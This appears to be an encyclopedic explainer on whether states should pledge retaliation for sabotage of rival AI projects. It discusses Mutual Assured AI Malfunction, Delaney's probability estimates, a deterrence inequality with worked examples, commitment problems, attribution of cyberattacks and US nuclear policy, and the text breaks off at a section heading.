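# Committing in advance to retaliate for sabotage of AI projects: credibility, escalation and giving in to threats

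## Sabotage of AI projects and the pledge to retaliate for it

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and international security, a retaliation pledge is a state's advance commitment to respond severely if another state sabotages its AI projects. Sabotage covers any deliberate act meant to slow or stop such a project, from covert interference with a computer network to missile strikes on a data center.

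Since 2025, several writers on AI policy have predicted that a great power that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, will attack the rival's program rather than let it finish. A state that wants to keep building could negotiate, slow down or bury its data centers. It could also try to deter the attacker by pledging to retaliate.

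### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

The fear starts from the possibility that AI systems take over AI research. If a developer's systems could do all the work of its researchers, it could run many of them at machine speed, use the results to build better systems, and then use those to continue the research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Adam Khoja works there.) They argue that once a recursion starts, a lead of a few months could widen until rivals cannot catch up.

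The most extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the pace of development more than any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could answer them, and might in the end neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Whatever the leader's intentions, its developers might also lose control of what they build, which would threaten allies as much as enemies.

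Each link in this chain is open to doubt. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart, which makes a runaway lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn months into an unbridgeable gap. Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle to a bid for domination. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack, such as swarms of tiny drones jamming missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to make such a bid very dangerous.

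A state considering sabotage acts on what it believes, though, and even a false belief can do damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research institute RAND, trace the risk of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a strategy on this fear. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

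A state can act against a rival's AI project with increasing severity. It can start with espionage to learn how far the rival has got, then move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), then to more open and damaging interference, and finally to physical strikes on data centers and the power plants that supply them. Starting with the milder actions lets the state show growing alarm and gives its rival time to stop.

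Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think such sabotage would work, at least for now. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on staying ahead.

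The two propose the intelligence recursion itself as the line that no state should cross. They also want states to build a more orderly arrangement around it, with agreed steps of escalation, regular talks about what each side will not tolerate, inspection of data centers, and restraint in fortifying them. They do not expect this arrangement to last for generations, but it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable regime.

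Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well defy. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that will not stop, because that state has to divert resources into protecting its data centers and its refusal to talk reveals its intentions to everyone else. This is a more modest claim than that the threat deters, although they also doubt that any state would press on at all costs against such a response.

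### Two threats that point in opposite directions

"Deterrence" in this debate can refer to either of two opposing threats. Suppose that the United States is ahead and China is behind. Under MAIM, China threatens to wreck American AI projects if the United States races for superintelligence. Under the retaliation pledge, the United States threatens to hit back hard if China wrecks its projects. MAIM is meant to stop the race, whereas the pledge is meant to stop the sabotage, which in practice leaves the leader free to keep racing.

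Hendrycks and Khoja say that their proposal, MAIM, involves no retaliation. Critics had faulted it for lacking what made nuclear deterrence work, above all reliable retaliation and certainty about who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because mutual assured destruction rests on the promise to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM is preemption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state sabotages a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if no one has attacked that state first. For the same reason, MAIM can work without attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). A developer who expects unexplained failures has a reason to hold back even if it can never prove who caused them.

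("Preemption" is their word. Strategists often keep it for striking an enemy who is about to strike, and speak of a preventive attack when a state attacks now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Much of the sabotage under discussion fits the second description better.)

The reply successfully defends MAIM against that particular criticism, but it doesn't address how the sabotaged state will respond. A state that loses a data center to sabotage may retaliate whether or not MAIM includes retaliation, and a would-be saboteur has to consider that beforehand. The pledge is meant to convince the saboteur that retaliation will follow. Unlike MAIM, it requires attribution, because a state cannot retaliate until it knows whom to retaliate against.

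### The vocabulary of deterrence

Both threats belong to a body of theory that grew up around nuclear weapons, and a handful of its terms recur throughout the debate.

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the other side expect it to turn out badly. NATO countries deter Russian jets and drones from entering their airspace with the prospect of being shot down. Delaney uses this case to show that a deterrent can work without a precise trigger. No one has published a list of which intrusions will draw fire, yet Russia would probably intrude more if it were sure that nobody would shoot.

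Compellence, a word that the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using a threat to make another state do something, or stop something that it is already doing. In October 1962 the United States put a naval blockade around Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had placed there. The difference matters here because AI programs are already running. A threat that keeps a state from starting a recursion is deterrence, while a threat that makes it shut down a project under way is compellence, and the state has to back down in full view. (Which side in the AI contest is really doing the coercing is a matter of dispute.)

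A state can deter in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response to an act. The standard example is mutual assured destruction, in which the prospect of nuclear retaliation discouraged each side from striking first, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recounts. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a bicycle lock does by making the theft take longer than the thief is willing to stay.

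The retaliation pledge deters by threatening punishment. It does nothing to protect the data center and relies wholly on what happens after an attack. MAIM works mostly by denial, though it resembles punishment, because the racing state is supposed to conclude that its project will never finish. Rehman's objection rests on the point that denial takes away the prize but adds no further penalty. Defenders of an AI program can also use denial, by spreading a training run over many sites or by making the whole industry harder to cripple, which is part of what Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

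A threat is credible to the degree that the threatened party believes it is real. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so an American government might mistake a serious Chinese threat for another bluff. The pledge to retaliate also has a credibility problem, because striking back would not restore a destroyed data center and might start a war that the victim would rather avoid.

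People tend to forget that part of a threat is assurance, the promise that whoever complies will not be harmed. A parking warden who tickets every car on the street, including the properly parked ones, gives nobody a reason to park properly. Similarly, a threat to retaliate for attacks on data centers persuades only a state that thinks it will be safe if it leaves them alone. If China believes that American superintelligence would end its status as a great power whether or not China attacks, even the most frightening pledge may fail.

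### Delaney's estimate of whether sabotage would work

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has set out the MAIM argument in a form that shows where a retaliation pledge would act. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, and he breaks the argument into three premises, each with his own rough probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar (about 70%).
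2. If so, China will resort to sabotage (about 60%).
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

He counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The second premise holds only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. He lists the possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, untraceable sabotage (such as hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections), frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent. Their likelihood drops steeply with severity.

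Delaney argues that China might take such risks because most states value sovereignty above all else, and because no promise the United States makes beforehand can easily bind it once no one is strong enough to enforce it. He also gives reasons China might hold back. It might keep up by copying or stealing models, and there is no clear moment to strike, since a developer can enlarge its training runs gradually. China might also fear escalation, as it may reasonably expect fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil, especially if the United States has publicly committed itself to respond.

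On the third premise, he thinks American voters care much less about dominating the world than about avoiding nuclear war. China would also probably agree to restrain its own AI program in exchange, because a government alarmed enough to attack other countries' projects would be willing to stop its own. But hawks in Washington may see any settlement as submission, or the United States may continue its program in hardened underground sites.

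Multiplying the three figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%, which is Delaney's probability that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. This estimate is one analyst's judgement, and the multiplication is rough. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but he also notes that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

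The same figures imply two other probabilities that he does not state. The first two premises together give a 42% chance that China both fears the worst and does serious damage. Excluding the cases in which the United States then backs down leaves about a 17% chance that sabotage happens and the United States does not yield. A retaliation pledge is meant to lower the 42% by deterring China. If it fails to deter China, it makes the United States less likely to back down, which raises the 17% chance of an outcome in which the threat has to be carried out. So a pledge that the US government means but China does not believe could leave both countries worse off than no pledge.

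Delaney argues that whether to make the pledge depends on how one ranks three futures: a war that grows out of sabotage and turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown in which the United States and China share the future, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. That ranking depends in turn on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with or without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

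For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, he suggests making sabotage easier and less deadly, for example by building data centers in remote places and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then monitor the projects and sabotage them without missiles. For those who prefer the race, he suggests hardening data centers, distributing training, taking steps to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it, and making a credible commitment to severe retaliation.

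He then gives a separate reason for the pledge. Someone who strongly dislikes the prospect of China controlling a large part of the future may want the United States not to give in to threats of sabotage. Such a person need not be enthusiastic about racing. They could think the United States ought to slow down for safety reasons and still object to its doing so in response to a Chinese threat.

### The same contest with the roles reversed

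Delaney says the same logic would apply if China led America, or if the country behind America were Russia. He thinks Russia might have more reason to resort to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Washington has begun to consider the case in which China leads. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants faced a Chinese crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. They debated how American security would suffer if China built it first. They also had to judge whether the technical claims they were given were true. A government deciding whether to commit sabotage would have to do the same, with more at stake.

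In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what each government would face as the moment approaches. His recommendations include having officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China has it first.

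The press made Stokes's exercise sound like a call for an attack, but it tests whether to intervene and does not propose bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* also attributed to Stokes the view that AGI is inevitable. He assumes its arrival only for the sake of analysis and explicitly declines to judge whether or when it will come. Stokes also weakens the usual motive for sabotage by arguing that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

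Still, Stokes includes strikes among the options he discusses. TechRadar quotes him as ranking physical attack last, after infiltration and cyberattack, as the option that would "carry the most escalation risk". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he said conventional munitions can destroy data centers, and that at an online event he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to study scenarios for disrupting a Chinese project. TechRadar also quotes him as writing that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That expectation makes the less escalatory forms of sabotage attractive, and a Chinese pledge to retaliate for cyberattacks would directly challenge it.

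China's government has made no such pledge in response to Stokes, as far as the coverage shows, but a state newspaper came close to the tone of one. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* likened talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, recalled that both countries have nuclear weapons, and said the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration". The editorial doesn't commit anyone to act, and it specifies neither what would trigger a response nor what the response would be. It still raises a problem for Americans who favour a retaliation pledge. If threatening severe retaliation ought to protect American data centers from China, the same threat from China would protect Chinese ones, including any project that Washington had decided it could not allow China to finish.

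## When the threat of retaliation deters an attacker

A pledge to retaliate, whichever country makes it, works only if the other country concludes that attacking would leave it worse off than waiting. Writing that comparison as one line of algebra makes it easier to see which of the attacker's beliefs a threat can change.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose China is behind and is deciding whether to sabotage an American project. If it waits, it sees some chance, d, that the United States will use superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a loss of size L. China's expected loss from waiting is then d·L.

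An attack would lower the chance from d to d', since the American project would finish later or not at all. The operation itself would cost China something, k, which includes lost trade as well as spent weapons. The United States might also retaliate. China puts the chance of that at r and the harm it would suffer at C. The expected cost of attacking is therefore d'·L + r·C + k. China holds back when this is larger than d·L, which is the same as saying:

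r·C + k > (d − d')·L

The left side is the expected harm to the attacker from attacking, and the right side is the danger that the attack would remove. A retaliation pledge affects r and C, but it doesn't reduce China's fear of superintelligence or make an attack less effective.

Every term here reflects what China believes, which may be wrong. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that how fast AI is really advancing matters less for deterring attacks on AI programs than what leaders think about it. Similarly, if China thinks there is a 5% chance that an American president will retaliate, r is 0.05, even if the president is certain to do so.

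L is the hardest term to estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, found a similar problem with MAIM, which aims to deter the state that is racing ahead. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, describes the gains from superintelligence as "notably amorphous", and a rival's losses are no clearer.

The inequality is also a simplification. It treats China as a single decision-maker who weighs outcomes by their probability, and it uses d to cover everything else China might do while waiting, such as copying American models or negotiating. Finally, it assumes assurance, meaning that China will not be punished if it holds back.

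### A worried state and a desperate one

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the right side. L is 100, so every other loss is scaled relative to near-total disempowerment, and k is 0.

A worried China might think it has a 30% chance of disempowerment if it waits and a 20% chance if it attacks. If disempowerment counts as a loss of 100, attacking gains China (0.3 − 0.2) × 100, or 10. If retaliation would be a loss of 40, the threat deters China as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 25% likely, since 0.25 × 40 is 10.

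A desperate China thinks the chance is 90% if it waits and 40% if it attacks, so attacking gains it 50. If retaliation still costs 40, even certain retaliation would not deter it. The threat can work only if C, the cost of retaliation, exceeds 50. China holds back only if it thinks retaliation is more likely than the probability given in the table.

| Cost of retaliation (C) | Worried state (attack gains 10) | Desperate state (attack gains 50) |
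|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | No chance is high enough |
| 60 | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 25% |

Threatening something worse doesn't always solve this problem, because the United States would have to live with the consequences of carrying out its threat, and the worse those are, the less China will expect it to follow through. Deterrence depends on the product of r and C. If China thinks there is an even chance of retaliation that would make it lose 40, its expected loss is 20, which is enough to stop the worried state. If the United States instead threatens something that would make China lose 100, and China puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is only 10, which just fails to stop it.

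The inequality also overstates how well a threat works on a desperate state. It adds the two losses together, even though a country already ruined by one can't be ruined again by the other. Suppose that retaliation would be as ruinous as disempowerment (C = 100). If the losses are added, the threat deters the desperate state when the chance of retaliation, r, is above 50%. If ruin counts only once and the two dangers are independent, China's chance of ruin after attacking is 0.4 + 0.6r, which exceeds the 0.9 chance it faces without attacking only when r is above 83%. For the worried state, the same correction raises the threshold only from 10% to 12.5%.

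### Why a state that expects to lose everything is hard to deter

Two countries in the desperate case may fail to make a deal, even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some division of the whole should therefore leave both better off than war. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that this can happen even if each knows everything about the other's strength and aims. The division has to last, and a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to respect it once it is strong enough to demand more.

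For example, again with invented numbers, two states share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently give the winner all the benefits but destroy a fifth of them, leaving 80 a year. If they fought today, the declining state would have a 60% chance of winning and the rising state a 40% chance. The declining state could therefore expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year, and the rising state 32. Both would do better with an even split, which gives each 50 a year.

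Next year, though, the rising state's chance of winning will be 70%. It could then expect 56 a year from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 44 for the declining state. Since 44 is less than 48, the declining state attacks now. Even if the rising state offered the entire 100 in the first year to prevent the attack, that would not make up for the declining state's smaller share in every later year. If the rising state's chance rose to only 60%, it would later insist on 48, the declining state could keep up to 52, and there would be no reason to fight.

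In Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefits minus what the two sides could secure by force. For patient states in the simple case above, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − w) > w, where Δ is the rise in the other state's chance of winning and w is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the declining state attacks when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

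Under the same formula, no shift in power can satisfy the condition if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, so even a state in steep decline does better to wait than to attack. A defender who pledges severe retaliation is trying to put the attacker in that position.

But this result assumes that a later war would be just as destructive, which gives the rising state its own reason to avoid fighting and so to leave its rival something. Superintelligence might remove that reason. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes the leader almost sure to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it do so while losing almost nothing. A state that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage has no reason to think it will be left with anything, so even a small chance of surviving a terrible war intact may look better than waiting. This is the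 desperate case, where d is close to 1 and promises do little to lower it.

Settling other disputes would not help much either. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that in preventive wars the main issue is power, and the particular conflict of interest is secondary. An agreement over Taiwan, for example, would not reduce China's fear of American superintelligence.

Better information also does not always keep the peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went and moved towards war as it became more certain. China could likewise attack because its spies gave it an accurate report.

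Other research on preventive war offers more hope about openness. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs on states that shift the balance of power by investing in their militaries. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state expects them to attack before the investment makes it stronger, so it does not invest and there is no war. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing. MAIM relies on much the same restraint, but the pledge to retaliate undermines it, because a leader confident that its pledge will prevent an attack has less reason not to race. AI projects are also hard for rivals to observe, since a data center serving ordinary customers can look much like one training a dangerous model.

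It is uncertain how often governments reason this way. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that quantitative tests are difficult because they need a measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and observed power is a poor substitute.

### How much a lagging state has to fear

James Fearon, whose earlier analysis of preventive war Powell builds on, gives reasons to put d low for any state with well-protected nuclear weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that no leader could have much confidence in a first strike designed by AI, because the operation would be extremely complex and nobody could test it in realistic conditions. The other side could also use decoys and move its launchers at random. Perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve, and a determined enemy could deliver a bomb without a missile. The state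 leading in AI might grow much richer and win more conventional battles, but Fearon thinks neither advantage would let it take over the territory or government of a nuclear state.

China might also keep up. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because a trained model's files are small enough to copy and poorly protected. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and let American firms do the expensive exploring, in which case there would be no attack to deter.

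Coming second may be less disastrous than L = 100 suggests. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing whether to accelerate their development of AGI. The runner-up gets a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once the winner has built it. The countries cannot attack each other in the model, so it does not predict whether a runner-up would resort to sabotage. But it does show that the desperate case depends heavily on the assumption that the loser loses nearly everything.

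These arguments could matter more than any change in the threat. If they persuaded the desperate state to lower its estimate of d from 0.9 to 0.5, with d' still at 0.4, an attack would gain it only 10. Retaliation costing 40 would then deter it again if the chance of retaliation were above 25%. But even if Fearon is right, the arguments have to convince Beijing.

### What an attack would gain

The other half of the right side is d', which depends on how long an attack would delay the American project and what China could do in that time. A quantitative model of physical strikes on AI hardware gives some idea of the delay.

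The model starts from the amount of computation a country needs to train a system of a given ability. It treats better algorithms as extra computation, since a method that halves the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the chips. Its thresholds for superhuman AI and its account of how hardware speeds up software research come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model projects how much hardware the United States and China would have without an attack, subtracts what an attack would destroy or prevent, and calculates how much later each country would reach the threshold. The scenarios differ in the share of hardware lost, whether the attack also hits the supply of new chips, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the government pools the surviving hardware afterwards.

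The delays are roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by no more than three years in any scenario. Destroying existing hardware alone caused surprisingly little delay, even when the attacker destroyed 90% of it, because on current trends each year adds more computing power than the year before and the defender soon makes up the loss. Attacks that also reduced the supply of chips had longer-lasting effects. Continuing to destroy most new hardware as it came into use caused much more delay, but would amount to a prolonged war.

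Pooling hardware offset much of the delay. The model assumes that the government gives the leading developer nine-tenths of the surviving hardware and of any added later, and that the developer uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancelled the effect of a single attack on both hardware and chip supply. After some lighter attacks, the leading developer ended up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack.

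If these results are roughly right, d' may not be far below d. A delay helps China only if it can use the time to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or reach an agreement. An attack would also convince Americans that China was an enemy, so if the United States reached superintelligence anyway, it would probably be less inclined to use it gently, which could even make d' higher than d. The attack would also harm China directly, adding to k, because China depends on imported chips and the model's author expects that disrupting American supplies would badly damage China's own.

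Timing makes an attack even less attractive. An attack would delay the project most if it came before the defender had installed the hardware it needed, but at that stage China would have little evidence that superintelligence was coming. By the time the evidence was strong enough to frighten China, an attack would achieve less. The gap between d and d' might therefore never be as wide as in the desperate case.

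The attacker faces a similar problem in choosing the size of a strike. A small strike would be easier to present as a limited act and might bring a mild response or none. But judging by the model, only a very large attack would delay the project by years, and the larger the attack, the more likely the United States would be to retaliate. This strengthens the pledge, because the threat of retaliation is most credible for the physical attacks that would help the attacker most.

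A delay of a year or two may still be very valuable to an attacker. If the American lead is only months, a two-year delay could put China ahead, provided its own program survived intact. That delay would also be four times the six months Delaney requires for sabotage to count as serious. A three-year delay would not prevent superintelligence permanently, but a desperate government might gladly accept it.

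The estimates are uncertain in both directions. The model assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned pace, with the government paying if private investors pull out. The delays would be longer if the government did not replace those investors, or if AI sped up its own development less than the model supposes. The figures for China's share of the world's hardware rest on sparse data. The model covers only the loss of computing hardware, not cyberattacks, killings of researchers or sanctions, so the effect of the milder forms of sabotage remains unknown. It also assumes the damage without estimating whether an attacker could inflict it, and its author considers a successful Chinese strike on that scale nearly infeasible.

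### Why Delaney's premises are not independent

Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China will commit sabotage and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. The two are linked because the more China expects the United States to back down, the lower its estimate of r and the more likely it is to attack.

Suppose that China shares Delaney's 60% estimate and that a government that backs down does not retaliate. Then r is at most 40%. An r of 40% would deter the worried state if it would lose 40 from retaliation, since any r above 25% would be enough. The desperate state would have to lose more than 125 to be deterred at the same r, and that loss is worse than disempowerment.

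A pledge that China believes makes China less likely to commit serious sabotage if it fears disempowerment. It also makes the United States less likely to back down after an attack, because that would mean publicly breaking its word. Suppose the pledge halves both probabilities to 30% and leaves the chance that China fears disempowerment at 70%. The chance of serious sabotage then falls from 42% to 21%, and the chance that China commits serious sabotage and the United States backs down falls from 25% to about 6%. But the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to yield only falls from about 17% to about 15%, because the United States yields to a smaller share of the attacks that still happen.

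That is a success for someone who mainly wants the American program to continue, but the pledge has achieved little for someone who mainly wants to avoid a war, and it can easily make matters worse. If it reduces the chance of backing down to 30%, a standoff becomes less likely than it was without a pledge only if the chance of sabotage falls from 60% to below about 34%. If it rules out backing down altogether, the chance of sabotage has to fall below 24%. The attacks that still occur would also tend to come when China is desperate enough to attack despite expecting retaliation, so it may not stop when the retaliation arrives.

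## What counts as an attack, and who carried it out

So far, the attacker's calculation has been described as if the United States would know when China had attacked it. There would be little doubt after a missile strike on a data center, but sabotage through a computer network could leave the government very unsure. If it had promised to retaliate, it would first have to work out whether it had been attacked.

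Suppose an American developer is two months into a training run and the model stops improving. Before the United States can act on its pledge, the developer has to notice the damage, investigators have to show that it was sabotage and not a fault, intelligence agencies have to name the attacker, and the president has to judge that the act was serious enough to cross the threshold for retaliation. Each stage lowers r, China's estimate of the chance of retaliation. To use invented figures, China might expect the developer to notice 80% of attacks, investigators to recognise 70% of those as sabotage, the agencies to name the right country in 60% of the remaining cases, and the president to judge that 70% of those cross the threshold. The product is an r of about 24%. The worried state in the earlier example needed an r above 25% to be deterred when retaliation would mean a loss of 40. The pledge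 would therefore narrowly fail to deter that state, even if the president were certain to punish every confirmed attack that crossed the threshold.

### From a bad training run to a named attacker

Noticing the damage is probably the easiest stage. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so interference would probably show up long before the run ended. They could then go back to the last good version and lose only the progress made since. This limits the harm to the developer but makes the pledge harder to justify, because a few lost weeks of computing are a weak reason for severe retaliation. A patient saboteur could also aim for damage too small to notice. The developer may never find out that the model is slightly worse than it should have been, since nobody knows exactly how good it should have been.

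Hardware failures, software bugs and bad data can also spoil a training run, and engineers who see such faults every week will look for them first. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) calls a missed attack a detection failure, as when Iran blamed faulty parts for damage done by the Stuxnet computer worm. The opposite mistake is a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

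Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for a real attack. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, someone broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Attackers also try to cause such mistakes. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A capable attacker can likewise fake much of the evidence that investigators of the spoiled training run would look at, such as which systems the intruder chose, which servers the attack came from, and the language and style of the malicious code.

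### Precise thresholds and vague ones

Suppose the investigators do establish that China spoiled the run. The United States still has to decide whether that counts.

The pledge could set a precise threshold, such as any sabotage that delays a project by more than 30 days. China would then know which attacks would not trigger retaliation. Seven attacks that each delayed a project by 27 days would add up to 189 days, slightly more than the six months that Delaney requires for serious sabotage, but none would exceed the threshold. Strategists call this salami slicing. MIRI raises the problem against MAIM, as do Wildeford and Delaney, because a developer can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. A saboteur can use the same method. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both continued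 at a slower pace. MIRI admits that the sample is small, but a precise threshold would permit this sort of steady interference.

Lowering the threshold for retaliation doesn't solve the problem. If the United States promised severe retaliation for any interference, every suspicious fault would raise the question of whether it would keep that promise, and few people would believe that it would risk a war over a week's delay. It could instead base retaliation on the total damage from repeated attacks, but it would then have to establish who carried out each one.

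If the threshold is vague, such as "unacceptable interference", China cannot be sure which attacks would escape retaliation. But China may persuade itself that its own plan would not cross the threshold, and after the attack, a US president who would rather not retaliate can say that it did not, without openly breaking a promise. China can foresee this, which makes the pledge less believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity. They mostly discuss which kinds of AI development should provoke sabotage under MAIM, but they also make a general argument about deterrence. They argue that states can influence how a rival sees its risks through deliberate ambiguity and regular communication, as well as through precise red lines. Laws constrain people despite using loosely defined words such as "reasonable", they argue, and they consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.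 However, they say a term as empty as "AGI" would not work as a trigger, and they expect states to clarify their thresholds through continuing talks. If talks fail, a state can use a first, mild act of sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line.

Their main example is American policy on cyberattacks. They write that US generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They add that no rival seems interested in finding out exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

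### American nuclear policy on cyberattacks

Official documents support a weaker version of that claim. The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the first Trump administration's nuclear policy, says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure. The passage doesn't name cyberattacks and explicitly keeps some ambiguity about what would lead to a nuclear response.

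A leaked earlier draft came closer to naming them. According to *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (Defense News, 2018), it had a line about deterring Russian strategic attacks, including attacks in space and cyberspace on the systems that control American nuclear weapons. The Pentagon replaced that line with a more general statement in the published version.

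Officials were somewhat more forthcoming in person. At the US Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a reporter asked whether the United States meant to threaten nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack that did great damage to infrastructure. John Rood, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, answered that the context would matter a great deal. If a non-nuclear attack had substantial effects on American infrastructure and people, the government would consider the appropriate response, "perhaps to include nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times also reported, in *Trump strategy review calls for building smaller nuclear weapons* (2018), that officials said the new wording was meant to deter large-scale cyber warfare.

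The Biden administration kept open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), the country relied on nuclear weapons to deter both nuclear attacks and "high consequence attacks of a strategic nature using non-nuclear means", with a very high bar for using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* quotes a passage that limits this to "a narrow range" of such non-nuclear attacks. In 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons in regional wars. The Greek news site Newsbomb, citing a *Washington Times* report, said that official policy on when the United States would use them had not changed.

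The government has said that it might respond with nuclear weapons, so Hendrycks and Khoja's "would" overstates official policy. Individual generals may have made stronger statements, but the president makes the decision.

The power grid is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rival gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime and might leave the grid alone without any nuclear threat. A state that fears American superintelligence, however, could gain a lot by spoiling a training run. A spoiled run that kills nobody is also far from the extreme circumstances in the documents. Existing nuclear ambiguity therefore gives AI projects little protection against the milder kinds of sabotage.

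The United States could pledge a military response to missile strikes on data centers or killings of researchers, which are hard to disguise as lesser attacks. It could keep its threatened response to network intrusions vague and well short of war. China would then have more room for small attacks but less reason to doubt that the United States would retaliate for large ones.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

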